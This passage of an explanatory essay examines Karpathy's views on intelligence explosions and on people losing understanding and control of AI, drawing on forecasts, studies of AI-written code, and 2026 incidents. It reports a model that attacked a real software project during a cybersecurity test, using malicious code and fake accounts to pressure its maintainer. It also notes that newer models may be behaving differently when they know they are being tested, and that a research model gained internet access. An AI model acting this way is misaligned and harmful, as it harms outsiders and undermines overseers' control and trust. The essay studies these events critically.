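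Paul Christiano, whose 2019 post included the slow "whimper", now warns of something much faster. Patel reported that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can, and wants them to pause work on better algorithms until safety catches up.

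Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he said the dispute is over whether AI can keep improving itself on a fixed stock of computer chips. He put the chance of such an explosion within three years at 10 to 20%, because he doesn't think the evidence supports a higher figure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, put it above 50%. They agreed that the difference wasn't huge, since even Erdil's figure is high enough that the world ought to have a plan.

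### Karpathy's own experiments

Karpathy has been automating AI research himself. In the interview he said coding models had been little help when he wrote nanochat, a stripped-down version of ChatGPT. But in March 2026 he reported that an AI agent had run about 700 experiments on training a small language model and found about 20 improvements. These improvements cut the training time of a larger model by 11%.

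That is a modest gain, and a person chose the goal and how to measure it. But the success rate of about 3% shows a limit to his argument from reliability. Unlike a car, a researcher that fails 97% of the time is still useful if its failures use few resources and it can recognize its successes. AI could therefore speed up AI research long before it is reliable enough to drive a car or run a hospital.

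His job at Anthropic is to use Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Taking the job doesn't mean he now expects a sudden intelligence explosion. He had already said in October that labs using AI to build better AI was business as usual, and someone who expects steady gains has good reason to work on them.

### Fast, single and seized are different things

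People who argue about a sudden intelligence explosion are often debating three questions together, namely how fast AI would improve, how many systems would lead, and how humans would lose power. Karpathy's answer on speed looks weaker than it did in 2025, but his other answers don't depend on it.

The equation can show how the speed of growth affects the number of systems. Suppose one lab starts with a capability of 1.1 and its rival with 1, and each builds only on its own work. With k = 1, the leader stays 10% ahead, but with k = 2, it is 22% ahead after 25 years and has 11 times its rival's capability after 45. This argument for a single winner assumes that the labs learn nothing from each other. If researchers change jobs, rivals copy published methods, and spies steal unpublished ones, the laggards keep catching up, and a very fast rise could produce many competing systems.

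Speed also doesn't determine whether anyone seizes power. After a slow rise, machines that people had trusted for decades could still stage a coup, while in a fast one, officials and managers who couldn't keep up could lose control without a coup by handing over one decision after another. The events of Karpathy's novel about competing entities could take place over fifty years or five, though five years would give his students very little time to learn anything useful.

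## Are people losing understanding and control of AI systems?

Within three months of the interview, Karpathy described his own loss of understanding. On 26 December 2025 he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 recounts in *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). He compared the new coding agents and the tools around them to a machine from another planet that had arrived without a manual. By March he had almost stopped writing code by hand. Feeling behind may only mean that a programmer has many new tools to learn, but he went on to make larger claims in 2026.

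### Moltbook

On 30 January 2026 Karpathy wrote about Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and humans may only watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht had begun building it two days earlier, and by the following Monday its claimed membership had reached 1.5 million agents, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Karpathy called it "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent" and shared screenshots of a post asking for private spaces where humans couldn't watch the bots talk. Business Today (2026) relayed *MIT Technology Review*'s finding that a human posing as a bot had written the post.

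Critics accused Karpathy of hype. He agreed that the site was a "dumpster fire" and advised people not to run such agents on their own computers. He had tried this only on an isolated machine, and "even then I was scared", as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*. He still thought large networks of agents mattered. Kantrowitz (2026), in *MoltBook Is A Warning*, quotes him on "automations that we barely even understand individually, let alone a network". Karpathy said he didn't know whether a coordinated "skynet" (the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films) was coming, but he was sure that people were getting "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale". This resembles the "hot pot" he described in his October interview, with many systems and no mastermind.

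Moltbook itself is weak evidence that people are losing control of AI agents. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. *On Moltbook* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes an executive at a company that builds agents for businesses, who told *MIT Technology Review* that nothing on the site happened without explicit human direction. That is probably an overstatement, since the blogger Scott Alexander connected his own agent and it wrote posts much like the others. Agents probably did write much of Moltbook, but at the request of the people who had started them.

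The site's poor security is better evidence for Karpathy's worry. Schlicht had an AI write the program, which let anyone on the internet read the database and change live posts. Many of the agents reading those posts had access to their owners' files and passwords. Wiz found the flaw and Moltbook's creators quickly fixed it. Any competent programmer could have understood the mistake, but evidently nobody responsible for the site had checked.

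### What a person still has to understand

On 20 April 2026 Karpathy spoke in San Francisco at AI Ascent, an annual event that the investment firm Sequoia describes in *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). When asked what is still worth learning, he cited a line he had read on X: "you can outsource your thinking but you cannot outsource your understanding". A user called kache had posted it on 4 February, though people often credit it to Karpathy. Karpathy (2026) reposted it ten days after the talk, calling it a quotation he had been using a lot.

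Karpathy said he felt he was becoming the bottleneck in his own work, because he still had to know what he was building, why it was worth building and how to direct his agents. He had happily forgotten many details, such as which of several near-identical commands belongs to which programming library. But he still needed to know how a program stores data, or he wouldn't notice when the program needlessly copied large amounts of it.

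One of his agents had made a stranger mistake in an app he was building, where customers signed in with a Google account and bought credits through the payment company Stripe. The agent matched payments to accounts by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for the two would have paid and received no credits. Karpathy knew that an account needs its own permanent identifier, so he could see what was wrong.

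The kind of understanding people lose matters as much as the amount. Few programmers can read the machine code their programs are turned into, but this rarely causes trouble because compilers follow fixed rules and have been used for decades. An agent that invents its own way of matching payments has no such fixed rules or track record.

By October Karpathy was more worried about the amount. In a post on X around 11 October, he grouped the world's population by how much of AI they had seen. InternetUA's *Лише п'ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026) gives his rough guesses: about six billion people have barely used a language model, one to two billion use free versions now and then, 20 million use the best public models for serious technical work, and only about 5,000 have access to the strongest systems inside the labs, where thousands of agents can work together for weeks.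 Since he works at Anthropic, he is presumably one of the 5,000, and outsiders can't check what he has seen.

He also wrote that human review and understanding were falling behind. His examples, as 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂* reports them, were an incident involving OpenAI that people were still piecing together months later, and 722 AI-written mathematical papers that mathematicians would need a long time to digest. The same article goes beyond this backlog, saying that the 5,000 have witnessed AI's terrifying powers "completely out of control". Neither 凤凰网 nor InternetUA reports anything like this.

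### What the studies of programmers found

Programmers are a good group to study for a loss of understanding because they adopted AI early and their work leaves records. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 52 mostly junior programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them knew. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

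The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need to supervise AI-written code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it do all the work averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as people who worked without AI. Two who had it write the code and then asked it about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own methods, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. Still, the results fit Karpathy's hope that AI could teach people, not only replace them.

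The trial covered one library and one short session, and participants took the quiz straight afterwards, so Shen and Tamkin can't say whether the gap lasts. They also measured people failing to learn something new, whereas Karpathy was talking about a whole society losing its understanding over years.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company over more than two years, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within twelve months. By April 2026 output per developer had nearly doubled, and the company was labeling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

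The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that human reviewers commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewers covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | Spring 2026 |
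|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People at this company were commenting on more code than ever. But the amount that no second person had looked at grew about ninefold.

Software quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same code repository than a new feature, so there was no obvious rush to make repairs. These results count against the simple claim that less human review means worse software. He and his colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects, and that they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. Developers can also reverse a faulty change only after someone notices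 the fault. The study covered one company, which had an unlimited budget for AI tools and developers who chose how much to use them.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, found no evidence that using AI for review removes the extra load that AI-written code puts on humans. Interviews suggested that people often turn to AI for help with reviews because they are already overloaded.

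The AI labs have gone further than most companies. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). A careful engineer could still have read every line of that code, but some evidently don't. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who on some days realizes "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." These are individual remarks, but they come from the people best placed to understand the systems.

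Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm people long before any of it is too hard for an expert to follow. In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line. If volume is the main problem, companies could avoid some of the loss of understanding by slowing down and reading the output.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of a company's work and question the team responsible, with no AI in the room, much as examiners question a doctoral student. If nobody on the team could explain the design and what the code does, work that depended on it would stop until somebody could. The auditors wouldn't ask why the AI model behaves as it does internally, because nobody in the industry understands that well enough. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for frontier AI that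 requires such a test.

### Trusting a result without understanding it

People can sometimes do without the explanation. A proof assistant such as Lean is software that checks mathematical arguments. A human or AI writes the claim and the argument in a formal language, and the software's core program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. People don't have to understand why the argument works, but they do have to understand the claim and trust the core program, which is small enough for experts to examine.

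The same method works for software. Suppose an AI writes a program to sort a list of names, along with a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would also meet that requirement, since an empty list has nothing out of order. Whoever asked for the program has to notice this and add a second requirement, that the output contain the same names as the input. Once both requirements are proved, nobody needs to read the program to know that it sorts correctly.

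AI work can therefore be reliable even when people don't understand it. For example, if an AI's mathematical papers come with formal proofs, mathematicians can rely on the theorems now, even if they take years to understand the ideas.

This works only where people can state exactly what they want. A proof could easily rule out Karpathy's payment bug, but only if someone had already thought of customers with two email addresses. Nobody knows how to write in Lean that a hospital should treat its patients well or that an adviser should be honest, and Karpathy feared that society would lose control of outcomes like these.

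### The incidents of 2026

Patel objected in the interview that people can control things they don't understand, so the evidence about understanding leaves open Karpathy's forecast that people will also lose control. The most direct evidence on control comes from tests that went wrong.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The model submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off.

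The institute later replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The model attacked no less often when testers told it that its target was a real, unrelated person. When they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so better information about right and wrong would apparently not have prevented the attack. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

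For a time, the testers lost control of one system, and a stranger outside the test had to deal with it. That is serious, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). But the incident is far from a society being unable to control its AI systems. Testers switch safeguards off to learn what a model might do, and they learned that in this case.

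OpenAI's experience that autumn is better evidence that people can still stop these systems. On 20 September the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes the new arrangements, under which frontier training has no live internet access and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

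OpenAI, a leading company, stopped its most valuable work for eleven days in the middle of a race. That is evidence against the view that competition has already made stopping impossible. But the pause was short, and OpenAI made the decision alone. The public has no say over when a company uses its own halt system.

The 35 seconds also begin only when someone gives the order. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told Kantrowitz that one flawed instruction can spread through a swarm of agents in seconds. A person has to notice that something is wrong before giving the order, so control still depends on understanding. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee.

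In both of these cases, people noticed the problem and intervened. That is somewhat reassuring, but the list can't include incidents that nobody noticed. Neither incident could have revealed the loss that Karpathy had in mind. Evidence of that loss would be a society that wanted to change how it used AI and found that it couldn't.

### Are AI systems fighting off rogue ones?

In the science-fiction novel that Karpathy imagined, some of the competing entities go rogue and the others fight them off. Claude Mythos 5 was something like a rogue entity, but the institute and Anthropic, both run by people, investigated it. When OpenAI's models test the company's containment, or AI reviewers read most of a company's new code, AI systems are checking other AI systems. They do this because people told them to, and people can stop it.

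The closest parallel to the novel is in Karpathy's October post, which lists cyberattacks and defense against them at machine speed among AI's abilities. If software handles both attack and defense, the fight may be over before anyone has read the first alert, so people would have to give their orders beforehand and learn the result afterwards. But an AI that attacks the target its owner chose has not gone rogue. It fits the other possibility Karpathy raised with Patel, in which the tools obey their owners and society as a whole still doesn't get the outcomes it wants.
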